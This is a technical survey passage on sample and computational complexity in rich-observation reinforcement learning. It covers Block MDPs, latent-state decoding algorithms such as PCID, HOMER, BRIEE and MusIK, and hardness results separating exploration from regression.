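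Coverability, the constant C from the results on policy classes, depends only on the environment and the policies, while the Bellman rank also depends on the function class. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced coverability for agents that have to explore, adapting a condition on the data sets of agents that cannot explore. With M latent states per step, a distribution that picks a latent state at random and then draws one of its pictures gives C = M. If actions count as well, C is at most MA. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) gives the regret over K episodes as √(C·K), up to logarithms and factors that include the size of the function class. This guarantee relies on completeness, as GOLF's does.

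The measures so far are sufficient for learning but not necessary. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) proposes one that is both, the **decision-estimation coefficient**. Suppose the learner has a best guess of the environment and chooses a probability distribution over policies, and an opponent then chooses the true environment from the class. The coefficient is the reward the learner loses, minus γ times the difference between its observations and those expected under its guess, when both sides play as well as they can. A larger γ gives more weight to information. In the lock with the blank screen, if the guess is that no reward exists, the opponent can choose an action sequence that the learner almost never tries. The learner then loses nearly the whole reward and sees almost nothing that contradicts its guess, so the coefficient stays close to 1 until γ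 is of order A^H. Foster and Rakhlin stress that the same quantity gives a lower bound for every algorithm and determines how much the learner should explore. The upper bound also contains a term for the error in estimating the environment, which is at most the logarithm of the number of candidate environments. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) closes other gaps between the two bounds but not the one due to this term.

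### Which families survive a camera

An environment with many latent states might still be easy to learn for an agent that sees those states, for example because its values are linear in known features. In *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics*, Amortila, Foster and colleagues (2024) ask whether such an environment stays learnable when the agent sees only images. They give the agent a class of candidate decoders that contains the correct one, and they allow the number of samples to grow polynomially with the number needed when the agent sees the states and with the logarithm of the number of decoders.

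Exploration can ignore the number of images when the environment has a small set of latent states or is a low-rank MDP. Most of the other families do not allow this, including low Bellman rank, low eluder dimension with completeness, and linear Q⋆ and V⋆. Even if the learner knows the latent dynamics exactly, the problem can be intractable when those dynamics are random, though not when they are deterministic. To explore, an agent needs a good decoder from images to latent states, but it has to learn that decoder from the data it collects by exploring.

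These results are consistent with the guarantee for OLIVE, which assumes that the class of candidate functions of the images has low rank. With M latent states, every such class has rank at most M. But if the rank is low only because the candidates are special functions of the latent state, combining them with wrong decoders produces candidates whose errors no longer have this structure. Amortila and colleagues identify one general sufficient condition, pushforward coverability, which requires a single distribution that gives every latent state at least 1/C of the probability that any single transition gives it. With M latent states, the uniform distribution achieves C = M.

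### Additions from 2025 and 2026

In *Eluder dimension*, Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) identify a weakness in that measure. They study functions that pass a weighted sum of d inputs through an S-shaped curve, as the output unit of a neural network often does, and prove that the eluder dimension of the associated losses can grow exponentially with the permitted size of the weights. The exponent in their bound contains a factor of 1/4,300, so the theorem establishes exponential growth in the limit but is weak for weights of ordinary size. Counting only candidates close to the correct one reduces the dimension to about d times a logarithm. They use this localised dimension to analyse a variant of GOLF whose regret shrinks when the best policy has a low cost.

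Other work applies the same measures to new problems. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) uses the Bellman-eluder dimension for learning from human feedback. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that receive feedback only on the outcome of an episode, and it notes that most of the literature on general function classes still assumes completeness. Of the 2026 papers cited above, the one on low-rank MDPs adds constraints on behaviour, and the one on coverability adds privacy protection.

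The early theory of the decision-estimation coefficient mainly concerned average regret, but newer lower bounds describe risk more precisely. *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) proves bounds on the loss that a learner must risk with probability δ, and *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (2026) derives such bounds without the coefficient. These papers sharpen or extend the theory, but the designer must still give the learner a suitable function class.

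### Can anyone check the assumptions for real images?

The learner does not need to know the Bellman rank in advance. Jiang and colleagues first run OLIVE with a guess of 2. If it exceeds the number of rounds the guess allows, they stop it, double the guess, and run it again, so learning takes longer when the rank is high. If OLIVE finishes within the limit even though the guess is too small, its output is still nearly optimal with high probability, because a wrong guess never causes it to eliminate the best valid candidate.

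For real images the rank may well be high. The lock's pixels flicker independently at each step, so they add nothing to M. But a drifting cloud's position affects its later position, so it belongs to the latent state. A cloud with 1,000 possible positions can multiply M by 1,000 and OLIVE's bound, which grows with M², by a million. The game with a player and three opponents, each at any of 100 positions, has 10^8 latent states, so M² alone can reach 10^16. These figures are upper limits, since the rank can be lower than the number of latent states.

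The proof also assumes that a candidate takes only the current image as input. An agent that uses the last four frames to judge the speed of a ball still fits the definition of a contextual decision process, but the rank argument no longer applies. The three older frames were generated while the roll-in policy was acting, so they can carry information about that policy even after the current latent state is fixed.

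Realizability is harder to check, because Q⋆ is what the learner is trying to find. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that designers can rarely supply a class with an exactly valid candidate, and they prove that a modified OLIVE tolerates small violations. If the best candidates have average Bellman errors of up to θ, and the matrix differs from one of rank M by up to η, the additional loss is at most 8H√M·(θ + η). For the lock, the factor is 226, so θ + η must stay below about 0.0004 to keep the additional loss below 0.1. This is a strict requirement for a neural network, but much milder than in the environments from the last section, where small errors in a linear approximation made learning require exponentially many samples.

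Steier writes that completeness is "rarely checkable in practice" and suggests a diagnostic for linear classes. The designer fits value functions to data from random play, and if their Bellman errors on fresh data grow with the horizon, the features are inadequate. This diagnostic cannot detect inadequate features on the lock, because random play produces only rewards of 0. The fitted function therefore predicts 0 everywhere and has zero error at every step, whether or not the class contains Q⋆.

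If OLIVE eliminates every candidate, the class almost certainly contained no valid one. But OLIVE can also fail without detecting it. Suppose the class contains the function that predicts 0 everywhere, along with candidates that each predict a reward for some wrong sequence of actions. OLIVE tries and eliminates the optimistic candidates, leaving only the zero function. That function's policy earns exactly the predicted 0, so OLIVE stops and outputs a policy that never opens the lock. Its data would look the same if the lock had no reward at all.

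## Can an agent learn the hidden states from its observations?

OLIVE tests value functions on images but never identifies the agent's latent state. An agent that could identify the latent state behind each image would have a much easier task, because it could explore with a small-state method such as R-MAX. Several algorithms published since 2019 take this approach and learn a decoder from images to latent states while the agent explores.

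### Block MDPs

Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, named this setting the Block MDP and formally defined it. A Block MDP has A actions and a finite set of latent states, at most M at each step. Latent state s emits observation x with probability q(x | s). The agent sees x but never s. It chooses an action a, and the environment moves to latent state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The defining assumption is that no observation can come from two different latent states, so the observations fall into separate blocks, one per latent state, and a perfect decoder f⋆ exists that maps every x to its state.

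Because f⋆ exists, each observation is also a state in the Markov sense, with transition rule

P(x′ | x, a) = q(x′ | f⋆(x′)) · p(f⋆(x′) | f⋆(x), a).

The flickering lock is a Block MDP with M = 2. The lock with the blank screen is not, because both of its states emit the same screen. Every Block MDP has a Bellman rank of at most M.

An agent that knew f⋆ could replace each picture with its latent state and run R-MAX on the result, so the flickering lock would take no more episodes than the plain one. The decoder can make some errors. According to Du and colleagues, if it assigns the wrong state to a fraction ε₁ of pictures and the estimated transitions are off by ε₂, the resulting policy loses on the order of H(ε₁ + ε₂).

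This reduction covers rewards that depend only on the latent state and the action. The room where every picture shows a sign for the right action has only one latent state, so knowing it does not help the agent choose. In such cases, an agent that can reach every latent state can still collect good training data for another learner, which must then generalise across the pictures.

### Decoding needs exploration, and exploration needs decoding

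Learning f⋆ would be ordinary supervised learning if every picture came with its latent state as a label. Without labels, one could train an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct a picture from a short code, but the code may lose the state. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which one pixel shows the state and all the others are coin flips. Suppose the code has a single bit. Storing a coin-flip pixel avoids half an error per picture on average. Storing the state pixel never avoids more than that, and it avoids less if one state is more common, because guessing the common state is then already right most of the time. In the flickering lock, random play yields almost nothing but dead pictures after the first few steps, so storing the state pixel reduces the error less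 than storing any other pixel.

An agent can get better information from the effects of its actions, but random play rarely reaches the states it needs to learn to recognise. The agent needs images of the live state to learn to recognise it, but it can't tell which action sequences kept it alive until it has a decoder that identifies the state from an image.

The way out is to proceed one step at a time. A policy cover for step h is a set of policies that contains, for each latent state at that step, one that reaches it with close to the highest probability any policy could achieve. Given a cover for step h, the agent builds one for step h + 1 as follows:

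1. It picks a policy from the cover at random, follows it to step h, and takes a random action. Over many episodes, this produces observations from every latent state at step h + 1.
2. It uses these observations to learn a decoder for step h + 1.
3. For each latent state the decoder distinguishes, it finds a policy that reaches that state as often as possible.

The cover for step 10 of the lock has two policies, one that stays alive and one that doesn't. The agent picks the one that stays alive half the time and then takes the right action a quarter of the time, so one episode in eight reaches the live state at step 11. This fraction is the same at every later step, so the agent doesn't get less data from live states as it goes deeper.

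This procedure does not use the reward. After building covers for all 20 steps, the agent combines the policies for step 20 with random actions and finds the reward after about eight episodes on average. It can also reuse the covers for any other reward.

### PCID: predicting where the agent came from

The algorithm of Du and colleagues, PCID (Policy Cover via Inductive Decoding), learns the decoder by predicting the previous latent state and action from each new picture. At step h, the decoder for step h − 1 already exists, so the agent can label each picture with this pair. PCID then fits a regression to these labels that outputs M·A numbers, one for each combination of previous state and action.

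A latent state s′ emits its pictures without regard to how the agent got there. The best possible predictor therefore gives the same answer for every picture of s′, namely the backward probability vector, with entries

b(s, a | s′) = p(s′ | s, a) · ν(s, a) / Σ p(s′ | s̃, ã) · ν(s̃, ã).

Here ν(s, a) is the share of the data in which the agent took action a in state s, and the sum runs over all pairs (s̃, ã). At step 11 of the lock there are eight such pairs, all equally common. A live picture can only have come from the live state and its right action, so its vector has a 1 for that pair and 0 for the others. A dead picture can have come from any of the other seven pairs, so its vector has 1/7 for each of them. The flickering pixels carry no information about the previous step, so the best predictor ignores them.

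PCID next groups pictures whose vectors lie close together and treats each group as one latent state. It decodes a new picture by finding the group with the nearest vector. Finally, it counts how often each decoded state follows another and uses this small table to plan a policy for reaching each state.

This works only if different latent states have different backward vectors. Du and colleagues call an environment γ-separable if, with all pairs (s, a) equally common, the vectors of any two latent states at the same step differ by at least γ when one adds up the absolute differences. Deterministic transitions guarantee the largest possible value, γ = 2, because each pair then leads to only one state and no two states share a predecessor. For deterministic transitions, PCID finds a perfect cover with on the order of M²A²H · log|F| episodes, where F is now the class of candidate predictors,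 and a near-optimal policy with a further

MAH³/ε² episodes.

For the lock, the first expression is 1,280 times the logarithm, and the second is 6.4 million at ε = 0.1.

With random transitions, the number of episodes needed also depends on μ, the highest probability with which any policy can reach the hardest-to-reach latent state. Learning the predictor for one step takes on the order of M⁴A⁴H · log|F|/(ε μ³ γ²) episodes. The theorem applies only when ε is at most of order μ³γ/(M⁴A³H), which is about 10^-4 for the lock.

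Du and colleagues tested PCID on locks with four actions and three latent states per step, two good and one bad. In a good state, two of the four actions lead to the next good states. In one version, the observation had H + 3 bits, of which three gave the latent state and the rest were coin flips. They compared PCID with tabular Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration and an optimistic form of Q-learning with near-optimal guarantees, both of which saw the latent state directly. Each method had 100,000 episodes, and a lock counted as solved once the average reward reached half the optimum.

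On these locks, exploring deliberately helped far more than knowing the state. Ordinary Q-learning always had access to the true state but failed on locks of 15 steps or more, though a longer run solved the 15-step lock after about 170,000 episodes. PCID, which worked from the noisy bits, needed about five times as many episodes as optimistic Q-learning at every horizon, and the number of episodes it needed grew almost in proportion to H.

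A second version added Gaussian noise to the three state indicators. Gaussian noise can take any value, so the same observation can come from different states and the block assumption fails. PCID tolerated mild noise. At the highest noise level tested, a standard deviation of 0.3, it failed on a 40-step lock with linear predictors and on a 30-step lock with neural networks. PCID also tolerated too many groups, but with too few it could not separate all the latent states.

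### HOMER: telling real transitions from fabricated ones

Some simple environments are not separable. The "diabolical" lock of Misra and colleagues has two good states at every step, each with one right action, which leads to either of the next two good states with equal probability. The two good states at a step have the same predecessors in the same proportions, so their backward vectors are identical and PCID merges them. PCID's policies choose actions by decoded state, so the agent has to take the same action in both. At each step where the right actions differ, it has only a 50% chance of staying in the good states.

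HOMER, the algorithm of Misra and colleagues, also treats the two good states as one when it decides where to go, but it lets the agent choose actions from the raw picture. This is safe because of backward kinematic inseparability. Two observations are backward inseparable if, whatever mixture of previous observations and actions the agent plays, the probabilities of what came before are the same given either one. If one policy reaches the first observation three times as often as another policy does, it also reaches the second three times as often, so the same policy is best for reaching both. Two observations are forward inseparable if every action leads from both to the same next observations with the same probabilities. Observations from the same latent state are always inseparable in both directions. If two latent states are inseparable in both directions, no experiment could tell them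 apart, so merging them loses nothing.

HOMER finds these groups by training a classifier. The agent collects pairs of transitions using the cover for the previous step and then a random action. For each pair, it flips a coin. On heads, it stores the first transition unchanged and labels it "real". On tails, it replaces the next picture in the first transition with the next picture from the second, and labels the result "fabricated". A network then learns to predict the label. It receives each picture only as a code with a small number of possible values, so the code has to keep the information that helps distinguish real transitions from fabricated ones.

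The best possible classifier outputs

T(s′ | s, a) / (T(s′ | s, a) + ρ(s′)),

where T is the transition probability between the latent states behind the pictures and ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in the data. In the lock, ρ is 1/8 for the live state and 7/8 for the dead one. A live picture that follows a live picture and the right action gets 8/9. A live picture after a dead one gets 0, and a dead picture after a dead one gets 8/15. To produce these numbers, the code has to separate live from dead. If two next pictures share a code, they get the same output for every previous picture and action, and from this Misra and colleagues prove that they are backward inseparable.

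For each value of the code, HOMER then gives the agent an artificial reward of 1 for reaching a picture with that value, and learns a policy for this reward with PSDP, which takes its starting points from the covers for earlier steps. The simpler method of extending the previous cover's policies by one action can fail. Misra and colleagues give an example where one action at the start always leads to a particular state two steps later, but is not the best way to reach any single state in between.

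HOMER works for every Block MDP where, for each latent state, some policy reaches it with probability at least η. Its sample complexity bound contains a factor of 1/η³, and it has no guarantee if η is zero. A state that the agent can reach only once in a thousand episodes can therefore multiply the bound by up to a billion, even if that state doesn't affect the reward.

The experiments used diabolical locks with 10 actions and horizons of up to 100 steps. The final reward was 1, and an agent that fell into the bad state received 0.1 half of the time. At 100 steps, random play succeeds with probability 10^-100. Each observation encoded the state and the step in 128 numbers, with Gaussian noise added before a fixed rotation spread the information over all of them. Each method had up to 10 million episodes to reach half of the optimal value.

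| Method | Longest lock solved |
|---|---|
| A2C and PPO, two standard deep learning methods | 3 steps |
| The same two methods with a bonus for novel observations | 25 steps |
| PCID | none |
| HOMER | 100 steps |

A2C and PPO reached only the reward of 0.1. HOMER also recovered the latent transitions almost perfectly, with one wrong merger in 100 steps. PCID failed at every length, which indicates that the algorithm needs separability in practice, not only for its proof.

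### BRIEE and MusIK: no minimum on how reachable a state is

Nobody can check beforehand whether every latent state is reachable with reasonable probability. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2022) removes this condition with BRIEE, an algorithm that uses optimism instead of building covers step by step. In each round, the agent plays its current policy with a few random actions mixed in, relearns its decoders for every step from all its data, and plans again. The planner adds a bonus to the reward that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried an action in a decoded state. A state that no policy can reach with reasonable probability has little effect on planning, because the agent would almost never collect its bonus.

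BRIEE trains its decoder adversarially by alternating two steps. The first searches for a function of the next observation whose expected value can't be predicted from the action and the state given by the current decoder. The second updates the decoder so that the expected values of all the functions found so far can be predicted. When the search finds no more such functions, the decoder is good enough for the data collected so far. In a Block MDP, the correct decoder makes all these predictions possible because, given the action, the next observation depends on the current one only through the latent state.

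BRIEE also solved the diabolical locks at 100 steps, in fewer episodes than HOMER. Zhang and colleagues then gave the agent a reward for every correct action. With these rewards, BRIEE learned the 30-step lock twice as fast and needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes than PPO, whereas HOMER has to finish its reward-free exploration either way. In a third test, each observation corresponded to a probability distribution over latent states, so no decoder could map an observation to a single state. This made the environment a low-rank MDP, on which HOMER provably fails, but BRIEE matched a method that was given the correct features.

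Its bound grows as 1/ε⁴, although the best possible rate is 1/ε². *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) achieves that rate without the reachability condition. The paper's algorithm, MusIK, builds covers step by step like HOMER but learns by predicting the agent's own action. Practitioners have long trained models to predict an action from the images just before and after it, but this can fail. Misra and colleagues construct an environment where a predictor can predict every previous action correctly without distinguishing two latent states. The predictor merges them, so a policy can "reach" the merged state in every episode by always going to one of the two, leaving the other unexplored.

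MusIK predicts the action from the present picture and one from a later step. Suppose the agent is in state s at step t, picks its action uniformly at random, and then follows a fixed policy until step h. By Bayes' rule,

P(a | s, state i at step h) = P(state i at step h | s, a) / Σ P(state i at step h | s, a′),

where the sum runs over all actions a′. The denominator is the same for every action. The action that best explains why the agent ended up in state i is therefore the action most likely to take it there. In the lock, only the right action at step 5 is compatible with being alive at step 20, so a learner that predicts past actions well also knows how to act. MusIK works backward from step h in this way and learns at each step which action to take and which of the policies already learned for later steps to follow.

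The analysis also allows for a weaker cover, which can omit states that no policy reaches with probability ε or more. Omitting them can reduce the agent's reward only slightly. In a validation experiment, MusIK performed about as well as or better than HOMER and BRIEE.

| Algorithm | Episodes, up to logarithms and constants | Needs reachable states |
|---|---|---|
| OLIVE | M³H³A² · log\|F\| / ε² | no |
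| HOMER | M⁶HA · (M²A³ + log\|F\|) / min(ε², η³) | yes |
| BRIEE | M⁸H⁹A¹⁴ · log\|F\| / ε⁴ | no |
| MusIK | M¹⁰H⁴A² · (M³A + log\|F\|) / ε² | no |

F is now the class of candidate decoders. OLIVE's bound is larger by a factor of MA than its bound for a class of value functions, because OLIVE must also fit a value to each decoded state and action. The theorems for HOMER and MusIK count the latent states of all steps together, so M is 40 for the lock in their rows and 2 in the others. MusIK's bound counts only the samples needed to learn the covers. A policy within ε of optimal requires covers accurate to ε/(2MH²), which multiplies the bound by 4M²H⁴.

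OLIVE's bound has the smallest powers, but the algorithm is far too slow to run on large classes. The other three reduce their work to the kind of problems people solve when they train neural networks. Their bounds are poor predictors of their performance. At ε = 0.1, BRIEE's bound for the 20-step lock is 3.5 × 10^26 episodes, ignoring the logarithmic factor. Yet BRIEE solved 100-step locks with more actions in fewer episodes than HOMER, which had a limit of 10 million.

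### Clustering without a class of decoders

All these bounds assume that the designer supplies a class of decoders that contains the right one. Van Vuren, Sloothaak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes*, study what an agent can do without this knowledge, when there are n possible observations and each may belong to any latent state. Function classes don't help here, because the logarithm of the number of possible decoders grows in proportion to n.

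Their algorithm first acts at random. It then groups observations by which others tend to precede and follow them, and refines the groups with a likelihood calculation. From then on it treats the groups as states and explores them optimistically. Its regret over T steps is of order

H√(MAT) + n(M³A + MH³), up to logarithms,

when the random phase is as short as the theorem allows. The closest earlier result contained n² in place of n. van Vuren and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have a regret below the order of √(AT) + n on all environments of this type, so the dependence on n and T cannot improve.

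The gain over treating every observation as a state is large when T is large. A tabular method can lose on the order of √(nT) in reward. With a million observations and 10^12 steps, that is a billion, compared with two million for √T + n, ignoring constants and the factors in M, A and H. The loss still grows with n, though, because the agent can't use what it learns about one observation to tell which group a new one belongs to. For 84 × 84 images, n is too large for this to be practical.

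The theorem also assumes that every action in every latent state leads to all latent states with comparable probabilities. Random actions are then enough to explore the environment. In the lock, most of these probabilities are zero, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### Environments that are not Block MDPs

**Background events.** Here, as with OLIVE, a drifting cloud has to count as part of the latent state, which may multiply M by 1,000.

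Otherwise, the learned code can capture irrelevant detail, as can happen when HOMER's classifier has only two code values for the flickering lock. If the code distinguishes live from dead states, the classifier can detect the impossible transitions, which are 22 per cent of the fabricated ones. If the image also contains a slow cloud that spends equal time on the left and right, the cloud almost always stays on its side in a real transition but changes sides in half of the fabricated ones. A code for the cloud's side therefore lets the classifier detect 50 per cent of the fabricated transitions, so it learns the cloud's position instead of whether the state is live or dead. With 2,000 code values it could represent both, but HOMER's bound contains M⁸, where M is the number of code values, and a thousandfold increase in M multiplies that factor by 10^24.

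*Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) introduced the exogenous Block MDP for this case. Its latent state has one part that responds to the agent's actions and an exogenous part that evolves on its own. The paper shows that many existing algorithms fail in this setting and gives one that succeeds, PPE. PPE predicts the agent's actions from observations several steps apart, much as MusIK does. The cloud's position carries no information about those actions, so it doesn't help the prediction. PPE's guarantee covers only nearly deterministic latent transitions. MusIK handles random transitions, but its theorem is for ordinary Block MDPs, where the cloud counts toward M.

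Exogenous MDPs have a similar name but are a much easier problem. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, study tasks such as managing a warehouse, where the only unknown is an outside process like customer demand. The agent observes the demand and already knows how stock levels and profits follow from it, so after each episode it can work out how any other ordering policy would have done. It can therefore always take the action that looks best and never needs to explore. Liang and colleagues show that this approach fails if the effects of actions or the rewards are unknown, as they are in any lock.

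**Continuous latent states.** The position of a robot arm is a list of real numbers, so no finite number of latent states M describes it exactly. Rounding helps only for very simple machines. Six joints with 100 positions each make 10^12 latent states, and MusIK's bound includes a factor of M^10. Mhammedi and others used a form of multi-step action prediction in 2020 for control from rich observations, but their method is specific to linear latent dynamics.

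**Observations that do not reveal the state.** Small violations of the Block MDP assumption did little harm in the noisy locks, and BRIEE handled the lock where observations gave only probabilities over latent states. If the screen hides the state altogether, the exponential lower bounds apply again. One remedy is to treat the agent's whole history of images as a single observation, as Misra and colleagues do in a Minecraft example. But the history, like the last four frames of a game, depends on the agent's route as well as its present latent state, so the assumption no longer strictly holds.

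The PCID, HOMER and BRIEE experiments used synthetic vectors instead of real images. These vectors had at most a few hundred numbers, and a single linear layer could decode them. An 84 × 84 frame has 55 times as many numbers as HOMER's longest observation, and the part that matters may be a nine-pixel key that can appear anywhere in the frame. Misra and colleagues left tests on real-world tasks to future work.

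## Can the algorithms that use few samples also be run in reasonable time?

The bounds for LSVEE and OLIVE cover only the number of episodes, not the computation between them. In every round, OLIVE must find the candidate that predicts the highest reward among those that passed all earlier tests, and the only known general way to do this is to check the candidates one by one. For the flickering lock with 20 irrelevant pixels, the class in the earlier comparison has 168^20, or about 3 × 10^44, candidates. A computer checking a billion per second would need about 10^28 years for one round.

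The problem is far worse for neural networks. A tiny network with 1,000 weights, each with 256 possible values, has about 10^2,408 possible settings. The sample bound contains only the natural logarithm of this number, about 5,500, so OLIVE could in principle choose among these networks with modest extra experience, but the computation would be infeasible.

Gradient descent trains a network by changing its weights little by little to reduce an error, so it doesn't have to try every setting. It is poorly suited to OLIVE's tests, which use only the episodes where the random action matches the candidate's greedy choice. A small change in the weights can switch that choice and make the measured error jump. LSVEE's tests compare a candidate's prediction with the reward plus the same candidate's best value one step later, so changing the weights also changes the target.

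### Borrowing a supervised learner

Theorists avoid part of this difficulty by assuming an oracle, a subroutine that solves a specified learning problem, and counting each call to it as one step. An algorithm is oracle-efficient if it needs only polynomially many oracle calls and other operations. In practice, programmers replace the oracle with a training run, which usually works but is not guaranteed to.

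One such oracle performs cost-sensitive classification. It receives a list of pictures with a cost for every action, and it returns the policy in a class Π with the lowest average cost. Suppose the agent in the lock can already reach live pictures at step 20 and acts at random there. If its action earns the reward, the agent records a cost of −4 for that action and 0 for the others. Otherwise it records 0 for all four. The cost is −4 rather than −1 because a random action matches any given policy's choice only a quarter of the time. A policy's average cost is then the negative of its estimated reward, so a single call finds the best last action, however large Π is.

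Dann and colleagues (2018), in *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations*, used this oracle in VALOR, the first oracle-efficient algorithm for the kind of environment LSVEE was designed for. They assume that every picture identifies its latent state, that latent transitions are deterministic, and that the learner has a class of value functions containing V⋆ and a class of policies containing the optimal one.

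Like LSVEE, VALOR searches the tree of action sequences depth first and turns back when it recognises a state. For each latent state it has explored, it stores some pictures and an estimate of the optimal value. At a new node, it uses a second oracle to solve two linear programs, which find the highest and lowest values predicted for the new pictures by any value function whose averages on the stored pictures agree with the stored estimates. If the two values are nearly equal, the search goes no deeper. By the time VALOR chooses an action, the values of the next states are fixed numbers, so the choice is a classification problem like the one above.

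For the lock at ε = 0.1, VALOR needs on the order of 8,000 classification calls and 32,000 linear programs, ignoring constants and logarithms. But its bound on the number of episodes is M³H⁸A/ε⁵ times the logarithms of the class sizes. Without the logarithms, this is 8 × 10^16, compared with 2 × 10^12 for LSVEE. Dann and colleagues also describe a variant with different oracles whose bound is better than LSVEE's.

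VALOR can attach a value to each latent state because, with deterministic transitions, it can return to a state by repeating the same actions. OLIVE also covers random transitions, but Dann and colleagues proved that it is not oracle-efficient unless P = NP, which would mean that a large family of problems widely believed to be intractable has fast solutions. Their proof uses small environments in which the agent sees the state directly, where all the oracles they consider run in polynomial time. The classification oracle, for instance, only has to add up the recorded losses for each action in each state and pick the action with the smallest total. Yet choosing OLIVE's next policy is NP-hard even in these environments, and even when every average is known exactly. If OLIVE could run with polynomially many oracle calls, those calls would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

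R-MAX explores the same small environments in polynomial time, so the hardness comes from how OLIVE chooses policies, not from the task. HOMER, BRIEE and MusIK later achieved oracle-efficient exploration in Block MDPs with random transitions. But each relies on a different oracle, and some, such as BRIEE's adversarial training, are harder to carry out than ordinary prediction.

### Exploration can be harder than prediction

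The simplest oracle for a Block MDP is regression. It receives pictures with labels whose average depends only on the latent state, and it learns to predict the label of a new picture. Any method that explores Block MDPs can also solve regression, because regression can be turned into a one-step environment in which the action is a guess at the label and a better guess is more likely to earn the reward. In *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) studied whether the converse holds, that is, whether an agent that can solve regression can also explore.

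Their construction hides the state behind a problem called learning parities with noise, in which a learner must find a secret string of n bits. Each sample contains a random string and one extra bit, which is 1 if both strings have a 1 in an odd number of positions and 0 otherwise. Noise flips this bit with probability 1/2 − δ. Without noise, the learner can find the secret from about n samples with some algebra. When the flip probability is close to 1/2, the best known methods take nearly exponential time, and Golowich and colleagues assume that the time grows faster than any polynomial in 1/δ.

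In a simplified version of their environment, the latent state is a random bit b and an episode has two steps. Action 0 keeps the bit and action 1 flips it. The picture of a state contains a random string, the noisy parity bit (flipped if b = 1), and an encrypted copy of b. Anyone who knows the secret can decrypt the copy, so a perfect decoder exists. To reach state 0 every time, an agent must read b from the first picture.

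A regression learner receives labels that reveal b, so it can subtract b from the parity bit and get an ordinary sample of the puzzle. With δ = 0.01, noise has flipped 49 per cent of these bits. An exploring agent gets no labels, but it has two pictures from the same episode and knows which action connected them, so it can combine their parity bits to cancel b. The noise of both pictures remains, and the combined bit is wrong 49.98 per cent of the time. Checking one guess at the secret takes about ten thousand samples for the regression learner and 25 million for the agent. Under the assumption, the time needed to find the secret can grow by a much larger factor.

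Random actions explore a two-step problem well enough, so the full construction has more steps. Its latent state contains a fresh random bit and a counter that increases whenever the action equals the bit. Reaching the highest count requires the right action at every step, and each observation contains that action only in encoded form. For every constant C, Golowich and colleagues construct a family of Block MDPs in which exploration takes at least N^C times as long as regression, where N is the product of the horizon, the number of actions, the number of latent states and log |F|, and F is the class of decoders.

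The theorem has several limits:

- It concerns reward-free exploration, in which the agent must learn to reach every latent state. The horizon in the construction is so short that an agent seeking a reward could succeed in about A^H time, which is less than regression takes.
- Regression itself takes more than polynomial time in these environments. Exploration could still take no more than the square of that time.
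- The regression data must come from an environment in the family. For arbitrary distributions of pictures, regression might be as hard as exploration.

A second theorem in the paper also covers agents that seek a reward. Under a different cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn these environments by calling a regression oracle, unless it requires exponentially accurate answers. Learning is hard because the agent has to supply the labels. In the flickering lock, it can use its own last action as a label, because the right action leads to live pictures and the others to dead ones. In the counting environment, every fixed sequence of actions matches half of the random bits on average and leads to the same distribution over latent states. The observations therefore don't help the oracle predict a label based on the action, and its best prediction is a constant.

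This also explains why some special cases are easier. Regression is enough if latent transitions are deterministic, because each reachable state then has a fixed action sequence that leads to it. It is also enough if episodes last only one step, or if the agent already has data covering all states.

### Regression on pairs of pictures

HOMER avoids the problem of missing labels by training a classifier on pairs of images to tell real transitions from fabricated ones. Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, call the general form of this task two-context regression, where the label's average may depend on the latent states of both images. They proved that an oracle for this regression is enough for reward-free exploration in Block MDPs, using a modified HOMER that no longer needs every latent state to be reachable with reasonable probability.

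They also proved the converse for every class of decoders that satisfies a mild condition, namely that there are two special states the agent always recognises. Their proof turns any exploration algorithm into a solver for two-context regression. Given two pictures and a label y between 0 and 1, it simulates a short episode:

1. The agent sees the first picture and chooses a number a between 0 and 1.
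2. With probability 1 − (a − y)², it moves on to the second picture. Otherwise it ends up in one of the special states.

If y is 1 for 70 per cent of the pairs with the same two latent states and 0 for the rest, a = 0.7 gives the best chance of moving on. So a policy that reaches latent state s as often as possible must predict the average label for pairs whose second picture shows s. The exploration algorithm returns such a policy for every s, and an ordinary regression on the second picture determines which policy's prediction to use.

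An agent that can return to any picture it has already seen needs only ordinary regression. It returns to one of several stored pictures, takes an action, and labels the next picture by whether it came from one particular stored picture and action. Each label concerns a single picture, so the agent doesn't need to compare pairs. Together with the separation of Golowich and colleagues, this shows that resets, which a simulator usually provides, can reduce the computation an agent needs as well as the experience.

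### Low-rank MDPs and the advances of 2026

Comparisons of pairs work in a Block MDP because all observations of a latent state are equally good evidence about where the agent came from. Low-rank MDPs, in which the transition probabilities are sums of d products, do not guarantee this. Rohatgi and Foster constructed locks that are low-rank MDPs with two latent states, separated by a flat boundary in the space of observations. A learner with labels can find the boundary in polynomial time. Without labels, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the observations after a right action from those after a wrong one, provided that a standard problem about noisy linear equations is as hard as cryptographers believe. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn to explore these locks, even with resets, although polynomially many samples contain enough information. This gap is larger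 than the one for Block MDPs because regression here is easy in absolute terms.

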